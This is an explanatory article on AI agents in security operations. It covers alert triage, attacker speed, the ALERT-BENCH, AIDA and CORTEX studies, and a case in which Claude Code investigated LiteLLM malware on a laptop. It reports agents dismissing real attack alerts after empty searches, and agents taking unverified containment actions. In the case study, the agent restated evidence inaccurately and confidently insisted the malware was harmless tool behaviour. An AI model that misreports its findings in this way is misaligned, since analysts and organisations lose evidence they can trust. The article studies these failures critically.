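# AI agents in time-pressured security operations and how they fail

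## Security operations, AI agents and why time is short

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and handles the first response. Large organisations often run their own, while others pay an outside firm to cover nights or to do the first review of incoming alerts. Many of these teams now give parts of the job to AI agents, which are language models that can search logs, run commands and, in some set-ups, lock accounts or disconnect machines from the network. Agents suit the work in some ways, since there is far more of it than people can do. The work also exposes their weaknesses, because usually the evidence is incomplete and somebody is waiting for an answer.

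### One alert, from log to report

According to Hubbard's *The Augmented Analyst* (2026), every SOC has the same core tasks: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats. A made-up but ordinary case shows who does each task.

An accounts clerk signs in from Leeds at 09:12, and at 09:40 someone signs in to the same account from São Paulo. The sign-in service records the time, account, network address and device for each sign-in. Nearly every laptop, server and cloud service produces records of events like these, called logs. The security operations centre (SOC) copies them into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, a searchable store of logs and alerts. The SIEM compares incoming logs with detection rules, which are written patterns of suspicious activity. One rule covers two sign-ins to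 the same account from places too far apart to travel between in the time available, so the SIEM raises an alert.

Very little of what a system logs gets this far. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, also runs a service that looks for intruders on its customers' systems. According to the company's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the service draws 14 million leads a day from 7 trillion logged events. It sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

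A tier-1 analyst, the most junior of three grades, picks up the clerk's alert. VentureBeat describes tier-1 work as triage, enrichment and escalation. Triage is the first decision on whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it for investigation. Enrichment means collecting the context for that decision, such as who owns the São Paulo address and whether the clerk is on holiday. Many of these alerts have a harmless explanation. For example, a phone that routes its traffic through a foreign VPN (a service that relays a user's connection through another location) produces this pattern.

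If the ordinary explanations fail, a tier-2 analyst investigates what the account did after 09:40, whether the same address touched other accounts, and how the intruder got the password. It also matters what an attacker could reach from the clerk's account. An account that is two steps from the domain controller, the server that manages accounts for the whole network, is much more worrying than one that opens a single mailbox. Tier-3 analysts, the most experienced, take over the hardest cases, analyse malicious software and hunt for attacks that no rule has caught.

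The next step is containment, which means stopping the attacker's progress, for example by ending the session, resetting the password or isolating the clerk's laptop. In some organisations, responders inside the SOC do this. Others pull in other staff when an incident starts, and some have a separate response team. Managers often want a say when containment would stop their department from working.

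Suppose the intruder got the password through a flaw in the company's remote-access server. The IT staff who run the server usually patch it, not the SOC. A patch closes the flaw but doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside, so the company also needs containment. Finally, whoever led the response writes an incident report covering the timeline, cause and damage, and lawyers work out which regulators and customers the company must notify.

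Real incidents seldom follow this order. Teams lock accounts before they finish investigating, and they file a first report before they know how the attacker got in. Each step then depends on findings that may still change.

### What an AI agent does

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a log search or a command line and using the results to choose its next step. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as planning, acting, reflecting and improving, with a short-term memory that carries context from one step to the next. In security operations, a program gives the model an alert and a list of tools, and the model writes a request to use one of them. The program runs the request and adds the output to the model's input. The model then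 writes another request or a final answer.

For the clerk's alert, three turns of the loop might go like this:

| Tool call | Result | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| Search the SIEM for the clerk's sign-ins over 30 days | 41 from Leeds; one from São Paulo, on an unknown device | Looks up the São Paulo address |
| Look up the address in a database of known attack sources | A rented server at a hosting company; no earlier reports of abuse | Checks what the account did after signing in |
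| Search the mailbox's audit log from 09:40 onwards | One new rule, forwarding any mail with the word "invoice" to an outside address | Writes its verdict: escalate |

Older automation runs the same fixed steps on every alert of a given type. Here the model chose the mailbox search because the first two results had left the question open, much as a decent analyst would. This flexibility means that nobody knows in advance which evidence an agent will examine. The agent's only information about this incident came from those three results, so anything else in its verdict is inference or guesswork.

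Some SOCs use a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, which reads and writes files and runs commands on a computer. It can therefore do far more than search, and it can cause damage.

The harm a wrong verdict causes depends on what the agent is allowed to do with it. An agent that advises can read logs and recommend a step, which a person then carries out. An agent that acts after approval prepares the step, such as a password reset, and runs it once a person agrees. An agent that acts alone resets the password and tells someone afterwards. Lazer and colleagues use a finer scale with five levels, from a model that answers a single request to one that plans, acts and learns continuously. They rate the risk at the top level as very high because such systems are hard to audit. Their scale grades how much of the work the system plans for itself. For a SOC, it matters more who authorises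 a change to a live system, which can differ between actions in the same deployment. Commonly, agents can triage freely, but a person must decide on containment when the stakes are high.

The best recent figures on autonomy come from *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), which reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, a company that sells AI for SOCs. Of the respondents, 13% limited AI to read-only triage and 44% let it recommend actions that a human then executes. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, and 13% extended this to medium-risk ones, so at roughly four in ten of these organisations AI can already make some changes without prior human approval. No respondent reported full autonomy without supervision.

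In a broader survey of AI use in SOCs by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 79% of 444 people working in security monitoring or operations said they use AI or machine-learning tools (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). Only 36% had made the tools a defined part of how the SOC works, while 43% used them outside any defined workflow. The category includes much besides agents, so 79% is an upper bound on agent use, and probably a loose one. The 43% is more worrying because it describes analysts who use a model on their own initiative, with no agreed way of checking its output.

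### Where the time pressure comes from

Security teams receive more alerts than they investigate. The median organisation in Kohgadai's survey receives about 100 alerts a day, while the mean is close to 1,000 because a few very large organisations pull it up. A Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners, commissioned by the AI company Crogl and reported by CIO Dive, found an average of 4,330 a day. The share of alerts that go uninvestigated was 28% on average in Kohgadai's survey, 63% in Ponemon's, and 55% in a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, described in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026). All three sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measured, so none of these figures deserves much weight alone.

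Even the low figure of 100 alerts a day would take 125 hours to investigate thoroughly, at the average of 75 minutes per alert that Kohgadai gives. That would occupy about sixteen analysts for a full shift, and about a third of the SOCs in the survey have fewer than ten full-time analysts. Sixty percent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter. AI use elsewhere in the business is also adding to the workload. CrowdStrike's hunters now see 2.5 times as many leads from the activity of AI agents as from that of people.

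**Fast intruders.** Security companies measure an attacker's speed by breakout time, the time between first getting in and moving to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. In Kohgadai's survey, an alert waits 55 minutes on average (the median is 23) before anyone picks it up. At those averages, even if the alert fires at the moment of the break-in, the intruder has been on a second system for about 26 minutes when an analyst starts reading. Some intruders steal data without moving to a second system. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, and the clerk's alert would look like an account takeover at the start.

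Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to another group, which then does the main damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent. This makes sense, but those alerts were the main work analysts used to put off.

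Some intruders move slowly. In the same investigations, attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed, up from 11, and in espionage cases the median was 122 days. Another twenty minutes of checking makes almost no difference when a spy has been inside for months. But an analyst looking at a fresh alert can't yet tell which kind of intruder it is.

**Fast exploitation of new flaws.** Published figures on how quickly new flaws are exploited seem to contradict each other. CrowdStrike studied flaws with a public proof of concept (PoC), which is code intended to show that a vulnerability can be exploited. It found that 88% of the exploitation it observed from January to June 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found a median of 80 days between a flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue and the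 first known exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. CrowdStrike counted attacks, and only those on flaws for which working exploit code may already have been public. Garrity counted 495 flaws, including obscure ones that attackers took months to exploit. Of the 495, 23.43% had been exploited on or before the day of publication, so defenders had no time between publication and the first attack. But the number of newly exploited flaws was only 1.4% of the number of newly published ones. Most new vulnerabilities can therefore wait, while a few need patching the same day. A directive from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls for patching in as little as three days where the risk is highest.

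**Legal deadlines.** Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report later, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The Commission expects the early versions to be incomplete. Under its guidance, quoted by TechTarget, manufacturers update their notifications as their investigations advance.

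CIRCIA, the comparable US law for critical infrastructure, will require reports of covered incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24 hours (Covington, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). The rule that puts it into effect was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino (*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). These deadlines are much longer than a 29-minute breakout, but they create a different pressure because somebody has to sign a statement of fact while the facts are still coming in.

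### Fabricated artefacts and unverified actions

Two kinds of failure recur across this work. One is the fabricated artefact, something an AI produced that looks like evidence or working code but is not, such as an invented log entry, a check that was never run, a field that does not exist or an exploit that does not work. The security company VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits in 2025, 16.5% more than the year before, and Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026) attributes much of the rise to fake or broken code generated by AI. A defender who finds such code has to spend time learning that it is worthless.

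An unverified action is a change to a live system made before any person or machine has confirmed the finding that justifies it. Suppose an agent disables the clerk's account at 09:43 based only on the São Paulo sign-in. At 11:00 someone discovers that the address belongs to the company's new VPN, and by then the morning's supplier payments have not gone out. If the intruder had been real, disabling the account would have been the right decision but still unverified, because the definition depends on the order of events, not the outcome. When data can be stolen in five minutes, acting before verifying is sometimes a sensible gamble, but someone should know that they are taking it.

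Time pressure makes both failures more dangerous because the check is the easiest step to skip. People notice when any other step is missed, since an alert stays open until someone closes it and a regulator notices when a form doesn't arrive. But a report reads the same whether or not anyone checked it, so a skipped check can go unnoticed until the finding turns out to be wrong. The writing gives little warning, since a model can describe a search it never ran as fluently as one it did. Crowley calls this hazard "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". An expert with only four minutes to check the output may not do much better than a novice.

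Faster agents make it more tempting to skip confirmation. Taking ten minutes to confirm the main finding seems a modest addition when a person has spent 75 minutes investigating, but it makes up most of the wait when an agent finishes in three. Among the AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 57% still require a human to review every verdict before closing the alert. At 100 alerts a day and five minutes each, that takes more than eight hours, a full working day for one analyst. A team that can't spare the analyst could keep the rule but only glance at each verdict.

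The two failures also make each other worse. An invented finding can lead a responder to take a containment step that destroys the evidence needed to show the finding was false. If a responder wipes and reinstalls the clerk's laptop because an agent reported malware on it, nobody can later check the disk to see whether the malware was ever there.

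## How agents decide which alerts to dismiss

Triage is easy to hand to an agent because it needs only read access to the logs. The agent starts from the alert record, which gives the detection rule's name, the time, the machine or account involved and usually the log line that matched. It searches the logs until it reaches a verdict, then records the verdict with a short justification. A dismissal closes the alert, while an escalation puts it in an analyst's queue.

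A "400 error" alert on a web server, for example, means that the server rejected a request. One such error probably comes from a mistyped link, but several hundred from the same address within a minute probably come from a tool that guesses the names of hidden folders. The alert covers a single request, so the agent has to search for the others. It might look at everything from that address in the surrounding ten minutes, or count errors per address over the day. Usually the agent also decides how many searches are enough. If it picks the wrong ten minutes, it sees only one error, which looks harmless.

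Some SOCs use fixed filters to resolve many alerts before they reach the model. *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks* (Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino) reports that at the data company Databricks, filters for known harmless activity resolve between 30% and 95% of low-severity alerts, depending on the source. Other SOCs leave the decision to close an alert to people. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agent that analysts could choose to use on live alerts, but a human still had to close each ticket and take responsibility for the decision.

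### Why a wrong dismissal costs more

When an agent escalates a harmless alert, an analyst loses some time and then closes it. If the agent dismisses a real attack instead, often nobody looks at the alert again, so the attacker carries on and the SOC never learns of the mistake. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls triage "cost sensitive" for this reason.

A simple model gives a threshold for how sure an agent should be before it dismisses an alert. Escalating always leads to one investigation, which takes effort c. Dismissing does extra damage L, measured in the same unit, only if the alert belongs to an attack. If the probability of that is p, the agent should dismiss only when p × L < c, or p < c/L. For example, if an investigation takes 75 minutes, the average in Kohgadai's survey, and a missed intrusion adds 1,250 hours of recovery work, c/L is 1/1,000.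 The agent should then dismiss only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the alert is harmless.

If one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, an average alert is exactly at that threshold before anyone investigates it. The decision then depends on what the searches find and how much weight the agent gives to a search that finds nothing.

### The ALERT-BENCH experiment

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built ALERT-BENCH to measure how well agents decide which alerts to dismiss. They took four days of logs covering a multi-stage attack from a public research dataset and replayed them through a live SIEM, whose rules raised alerts as they would in a working SOC. The sample contains 1,247 of these alerts, of which 225 relate to the attack and 1,022 are harmless.

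Each agent received one alert at a time and could search the SIEM, but it could not see the correct answer. The agent had to find the relevant evidence itself, which is much of what makes the task difficult. Some earlier benchmarks supply that evidence with the alert.

The model was always GPT-4.1, and the tools were the same. The researchers varied how the agent organised its reasoning:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and answers in a single pass.
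- ReAct alternates between reasoning and searching, up to five times, so that each result can guide the next search.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times independently and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own verdict and may revise it.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, writes checking questions for itself, answers them and may revise its verdict.

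The rates that Tsegai and colleagues report work out to these counts:

| Approach | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | Share of all alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 10.8% |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 9.9% |
| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 8.5% |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 14.0% |
| CoVe | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 10.9% |

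Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best and cost the least. It used 5,075 tokens per alert (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge for them). CoVe used 33,438 and dismissed seven in ten attack alerts. Self-Consistency, which uses voting, used 28,002 tokens and missed 31 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt.

Most of the misses were avoidable with the tools available. All five approaches dismissed the same 26 attack alerts, but each of the other 199 was caught by at least one approach.

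### How a 40% miss rate can look like good work

Three of the benchmark's measures matter most for a SOC:

- The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that the system dismisses.
- Negative predictive value is the share of dismissed alerts that really are harmless.
- Investigation load is the share of all alerts that the system sends to an analyst.

Direct-Prompt dismissed 1,112 of 1,247 alerts, of which 1,021 were harmless and 91 came from the attack. Those 91 were 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts, which is its false-negative rate. Its negative predictive value, the share of dismissals that were correct, was 91.8%. It left 135 alerts for analysts to investigate, an investigation load of 10.8%. A system that dismissed every alert would have an investigation load of zero, and 82% of its dismissals would still be correct.

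Attacks make up 18% of this sample, far more than in most alert queues. Suppose that one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack and that Direct-Prompt makes errors at the same rates. Out of 100,000 alerts, 100 come from attacks, and the agent escalates 60 of those and dismisses 40. It also escalates about 98 harmless alerts, so analysts receive 158 in all. It dismisses the other 99,842 alerts, of which 99,802 are harmless, which gives a negative predictive value of 99.96%. A system that dismissed every alert would have a value of 99.90%.

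That leaves a difference of 0.06 percentage points between an agent that catches 60% of attack alerts and one that catches none. Spot checks would hardly reveal it, because only about one in 2,500 closed alerts is a missed attack. A reviewer who rereads 200 closed alerts has roughly an 8% chance of finding at least one. To measure its false-negative rate, a SOC needs a set of alerts it already knows to be attacks.

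### When a search finds nothing

Tsegai and colleagues also went through the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations and found that the agents dismissed attack alerts much more often when every search came back empty. In 70 of ReAct's 225 attack investigations, no search returned any records, and ReAct dismissed 69 of those alerts (98.6%). When at least one search returned something, it dismissed 47 of 155 (30.3%). Self-Refine dismissed 96.2% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing and 37.6% when at least one returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

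Across all five approaches, agents dismissed the alert in 1,148 investigations where their searches returned no records. Of these dismissals, 211 (18.4%) were of attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample, so dismissing after empty searches was no more reliable than closing alerts at random. When searches did return records, only about 9% of dismissals were wrong.

An empty result means only that the query matched nothing. In the earlier case of the accounts clerk whose mailbox had a new forwarding rule, an agent could search the mailbox log for the clerk's name when the log stores only email addresses. Or it could enter 09:40 British summer time as the start time in a log that uses UTC, so that the search starts an hour late and misses a rule created at 09:45 local time. Either search would return nothing, as would a correct search on an innocent clerk.

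*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) sensibly treats missing evidence as support for a "no" only if the records are complete for the exact person, period and attribute in question. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". None of the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH had a step that checked whether the records were complete in this way.

Agents outside security have the same weakness. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites work in which agents treat an empty response as data, and other work in which an explicit error message stops them from inventing results. Error messages can't fully solve this for searches, because a search tool can't detect that it looked in the wrong place.

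More searching often made ReAct's decisions worse. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty results. This is a correlation, and some attacks may both leave few records and be hard to recognise. But on the 120 attack alerts where both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, ReAct escalated 79 and Direct-Prompt escalated a similar number, 85. This suggests that ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often found no records.

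### Checking its own answer

In ALERT-BENCH, having the model review its verdict before closing an alert lowered the number of correct decisions with both methods tested, Self-Refine and CoVe. Self-Refine changed 16 wrong verdicts and 79 right ones. Most of the new errors were false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. CoVe corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 wrong, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

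In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model retrieved no new records during its review. It reread the same evidence, with its earlier reasoning still in context, and reached a different conclusion. A SOC that adds "double-check your answer" to an agent's instructions may therefore make the agent less accurate, unless the agent also examines new evidence.

The agents also did not investigate more before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. The number of searches differed by at most 25% between the two outcomes. In four of the five approaches, agents had found less evidence when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Because a wrong dismissal can do serious harm, agents should gather more evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

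### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to address these failures. Its four components share a ledger that they can add to but never overwrite, so the evidence and every proposed verdict stay on record.

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches. It then has to commit to a proposed verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.
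2. The Executor, which is ordinary code, runs each search and retries it after a temporary fault. It records whether the search found something, found nothing or failed.
3. The Adversary, a model working in a separate context, sees the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for important evidence that is missing.
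4. The Judge, also a model, either decides or orders another round of searches, up to three rounds in total. It escalates only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.

In one case, a user's account had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from an internal address. The Strategist proposed escalation with 95% confidence because the logins looked scripted. The Adversary objected that the ledger showed no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert. But an intruder inside the network who already had the password could have produced the same logins, so even this dismissal relied partly on the absence of other signs of an intrusion.

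On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 10.8% for Direct-Prompt. Most of the increase was useful, since 84 of the 95 additional escalations were attack alerts. AIDA cost about 11 cents and took 12.7 seconds per alert, which is fast enough even when an intruder needs only 29 minutes to reach a second machine.

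If one alert in 1,000 were an attack alert, AIDA would miss 3 attack alerts out of 100,000 alerts instead of 40, but it would escalate about 1,270 alerts to catch 97. Only about one escalation in 13 would involve a real attack. At 75 minutes per escalation, each additional attack alert caught would take nearly 40 hours of analysts' time. Catching a serious intrusion would still be worth that time, if the team has it.

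Most of the improvement probably didn't come from the argument between the agents. The Judge overturned the Strategist in 31 of the 1,247 cases, each time changing an escalation of a harmless alert into a dismissal. This cut false alarms from 43 to 12, but the Judge reversed none of the Strategist's proposals to dismiss an attack alert. With GPT-4.1, the Judge also never requested a second round.

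The Strategist's lower miss rate must come from its searches. At least one search came back empty in only ten of its 225 attack investigations, compared with at least 97 for each simpler approach. Its instructions are to try other search terms and time windows when results are sparse, and not to treat a lack of supporting events as evidence that an alert is harmless.

A smaller test on 300 alerts supports the same conclusion. The Strategist working alone missed 4 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, but used 6,737 tokens per alert compared with the full system's 36,988. Adding the other components reduced false alarms from five to one. A SOC with little money could reasonably start with better instructions and clearer search results, then add the Judge if false alarms become a problem.

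### Limits of the benchmark

Of the 225 attack alerts in the main test, 220 came from directory guessing and scans for weaknesses in the website software WordPress. Both are forms of reconnaissance, in which an attacker looks for a way in. AIDA caught 217 of these 220 alerts. Among the other five, it missed all three for service scanning and one of the two for privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to measure how well AIDA detects these attacks, but privilege escalation alerts are the most dangerous ones for a SOC to miss.

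The sample's composition also makes AIDA's 97% weak evidence that it would score as well elsewhere. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the attack alerts, and neither fired on harmless activity in the sample. The agents saw one alert at a time, so they couldn't have known this. But a fixed filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, doing better than AIDA on both counts. The same filter would do badly on a real website, where broken links trigger those rules all day.

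An agent can also miss some alerts without missing the intrusion. One attack produced all 225 alerts, and a competent analyst who received any of them might have uncovered the rest. If an intruder triggers only one or two alerts, an agent that dismisses one may have no other chance to catch the intrusion.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second scenario from the same dataset family, with 337 alerts and more varied attack activity, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web path that appeared only once in a directory scan and found only the alert it had started from. The Adversary and the Judge accepted the dismissal. Reviewers who see only the evidence the investigator collected can easily overlook the same things.

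GPT-4.1 is an old model, dating from April 2025. Results under the same protocol varied widely among other models. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert test, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts.

Newer models don't necessarily dismiss fewer alerts. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) gave several general-purpose models real detections from Windows machines, with no search tools. Claude Opus 4.6 identified only 47% of the malicious detections, although it was right 96% of the time when it called one malicious. An agent that can search should do better, but it would start with the same tendency to judge detections harmless.

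### CORTEX

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, built by George Mason University and the security vendor Fluency Security, that divides the work by type of alert. One agent matches each alert to one or more workflows, such as impossible travel or a new user account. Other agents run the searches for each workflow, and a final agent combines the results. If any workflow escalates, the whole alert goes to an analyst.

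Erring towards escalation in this way makes sense. In ALERT-BENCH, escalating an alert whenever any of the five simpler approaches did so would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but it would also have raised 143 false alarms.

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations from production SOCs and treated the recorded triage outcomes as correct. On alerts that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines recall (the share of real cases caught) with precision (the share of escalations that were real). CORTEX had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for the single agent, but its median time per alert was 152 seconds, compared with 45.

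The paper gives no false-negative rate, and its F1 score can't replace one. An F1 of 0.78 could describe a system that catches 93% of real cases while a third of its escalations are false, or one that catches 67% and raises few false alarms. The false-positive rate is also hard to interpret because the paper computes it "on non-actionable predictions", which, read literally, would mean the share of dismissals that were wrong.

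The empty-search mistake is also a fixed rule in CORTEX's published instructions. For a risky Microsoft 365 login, the agent looks up the account's recent high-risk activity. If the search returns no rows, the agent treats the login as harmless, however high the login's own risk score. For a newly created user, the agent escalates only if the user is an administrator, which it can't tell if it can't find the user's record. The workflow for changed sign-in methods handles missing information better, because the agent escalates if it can't tell how old the account is.

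Another workflow escalates malicious commands in PowerShell (a command language built into Windows) only if the user is an administrator. It would close an alert about malicious code on the accounts clerk's laptop unless another workflow escalated it. *REFINE* (2026) criticises CORTEX's triage strategy because it can't update itself as an organisation's criteria change. That criticism is fair, but some of these criteria also look wrong from the start.

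### Accuracy figures from working SOCs

Companies that use AI triage on their own alerts tend to report much better numbers than ALERT-BENCH. Mostly they measure something else.

Khanna and colleagues at CrowdStrike trained a model to classify detections that human analysts had labelled, and a second model to estimate how likely each verdict was to be right. Analysts said they would accept automatic closing if 98% of the closed detections were harmless. The researchers set the confidence threshold to meet that target on two weeks of data. On the following week's data, only 90.8% were harmless, so 92 of every 1,000 closed detections would have been malicious, instead of the 20 the analysts had agreed to.

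The test data contained more malicious detections than harmless ones, so the percentage would be higher in an ordinary queue. But the drop happened within weeks at the same SOC. CrowdStrike's public article about the research, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, presents the test results as achieved at 98% precision and doesn't mention the drop.

Elastic, which sells a SIEM, reports that the AI in its own SOC went from 60% to 92% correct verdicts without a change of model. When accuracy was 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI's summaries. The team then gave its agents the written investigation guide for each detection rule, information about the employee involved, and analysts' reasons for closing cases under the same rule in the past 30 days. Some of this very probably helped, since much of an analyst's skill is knowing what is normal for a rule.

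Elastic measures its AI's accuracy by how often the AI's verdict matches the reason the analyst chose for closing the case, but the analyst can see the verdict before choosing. A Slack button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" now fills in the notes and closes the case in one click. If a hurried analyst presses it without checking the case, the verdict still counts as correct. Elastic has also let the AI close 12% of cases on its own.

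At Databricks, agents have triaged more than 18,000 low-severity alerts and escalated 3.2% of them. Shapton and colleagues found these escalations about ten times as likely to be real threats as the company's high- and medium-severity alerts, but their ground truth comes only from analysts' verdicts on escalated tickets. They plan to have analysts review the roughly 17,400 alerts that the agents closed or only monitored, but until then nobody knows how many attacks are among them.

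The travel company Agoda tunes its system to escalate too much rather than too little. According to ZenML's *LLM-Powered Security Incident Response and Automation*, a second-hand summary, the system agreed with analysts at least 97% of the time during three months of internal peer review and has misclassified no high-impact incident since launch. The summary gives no sample size, but the system handles a little over 400 alerts every 15 days, or roughly 2,400 in three months. If one alert in 1,000 came from a real attack, that period would include only two or three such alerts, too few to estimate a false-negative rate.

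## Investigating a suspect machine with a coding agent

A triage agent usually sees only what the SIEM has collected. A coding agent can work on the suspect machine itself, so it may find traces that no detection rule covers, but it can also delete them.

On 24 March 2026, Callum McMahon, a machine-learning engineer at FutureSearch, asked Claude Code why his laptop had frozen. He had no security training. He and the agent found malware in LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to many AI providers. McMahon reported it to PyPI, the public site from which developers install Python packages. He published the transcript in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026). It includes the agent's replies and the number of commands in each turn, but not the commands. Times here are in UTC.

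### A frozen laptop

At 10:52 attackers uploaded version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM to PyPI. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), they had stolen the project's publishing password through Trivy, a security scanner the project used on its own code. Six minutes later McMahon's code editor, Cursor, started an old FutureSearch plugin. The plugin needed LiteLLM but didn't specify a version, so the installer fetched the newest one without McMahon typing anything.

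The laptop became very slow. The process list showed about 11,000 Python processes, many of them running a command that decodes base64 text and executes the result. Base64 is a way of writing any data as ordinary letters and digits. McMahon photographed the screen, forced the laptop off at 11:09, restarted it and asked Claude Code to investigate at 11:13.

### Two harmless explanations

The agent ran 130 shell commands over the next four working turns without identifying the malware. The turn after those took ten.

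| What started the turn | Commands | The agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| McMahon's description of the crash | 37 | "Not malware"; probably Claude Code or another tool stuck in a loop |
| A few characters of base64 from his photo | 1 | "Almost certainly" a Claude Code session stuck in a loop |
| His request to read Claude Code's logs | 54 | Still Claude Code, though no log covered the crash |
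| His objection that the agent was studying the wrong shutdown | 38 | Processes left over from an automatic Cursor update |
| The end of a background search for the base64 text | 10 | Malware in LiteLLM |

The forced power-off had left little diagnostic data, so the agent analysed a different shutdown, at 01:36 that night. It found Python processes belonging to Claude Code and other tools, and concluded that such tools routinely pass code around in base64. It also reported that nothing had set itself up to restart after a reboot. But the malware had created a file for that purpose at 11:07, in a folder the agent hadn't listed. The file was empty, but it was still a trace of the malware. As in the triage experiments, the agent treated its failure to find something as evidence that it wasn't there.

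A software fault was a reasonable first guess. McMahon points out how unlikely it is to be the first victim of an undocumented attack. But gus_, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion McMahon started under the username Fibonar, argues that base64 passed to Python on the command line should be highly suspicious by default. The agent could have tested its guess by running some code through Claude Code and looking at how it appeared in the process list. It doesn't mention doing so in any of its replies.

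Instead, Claude became more confident on very weak evidence. The characters from the photo decoded to two lines that load standard Python modules, `subprocess` and `tempfile`. Many scripts start that way, malicious or not, so the lines were hardly evidence for either explanation. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, McMahon recalls that Claude became "adamant" that the processes were its own doing. He had seen plenty of bugs in Claude Code but still didn't believe it.

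The agent also changed the evidence as it retold it. Its first reply counted 21 Python processes at the 01:36 shutdown, 14 of them orphans (processes whose parent program had exited). By the time it searched the logs, it was describing all 21 as orphans running the base64 command. The only evidence it had given for the base64 command was the name of an internal function that Python uses for any code passed on the command line. The agent had apparently taken this detail from McMahon's description of the 11:09 crash and applied it to the earlier shutdown, and it then wrote that the two had the same symptoms. This small invented finding made the wrong explanation look better supported.

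McMahon directed the investigation to the right shutdown by saying that he hadn't been using the laptop at 01:36 and that an overnight system update might explain it. The agent's next timeline included the actual cause, which was the plugin's download of LiteLLM at 10:58. But the agent blamed a Cursor update that came a minute after the download, and treated the plugin as a configuration problem.

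At 11:40 the agent identified the malware, after a background search of installed tools found the base64 text in `litellm_init.pth`, a file in the installer's cache. McMahon's persistence had kept the investigation open until then. The search worked because it didn't depend on any theory of the crash. It looked for a known piece of text, which would have been in the same place on the disk whether it came from Claude Code, Cursor or an attacker.

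### How the malware started itself

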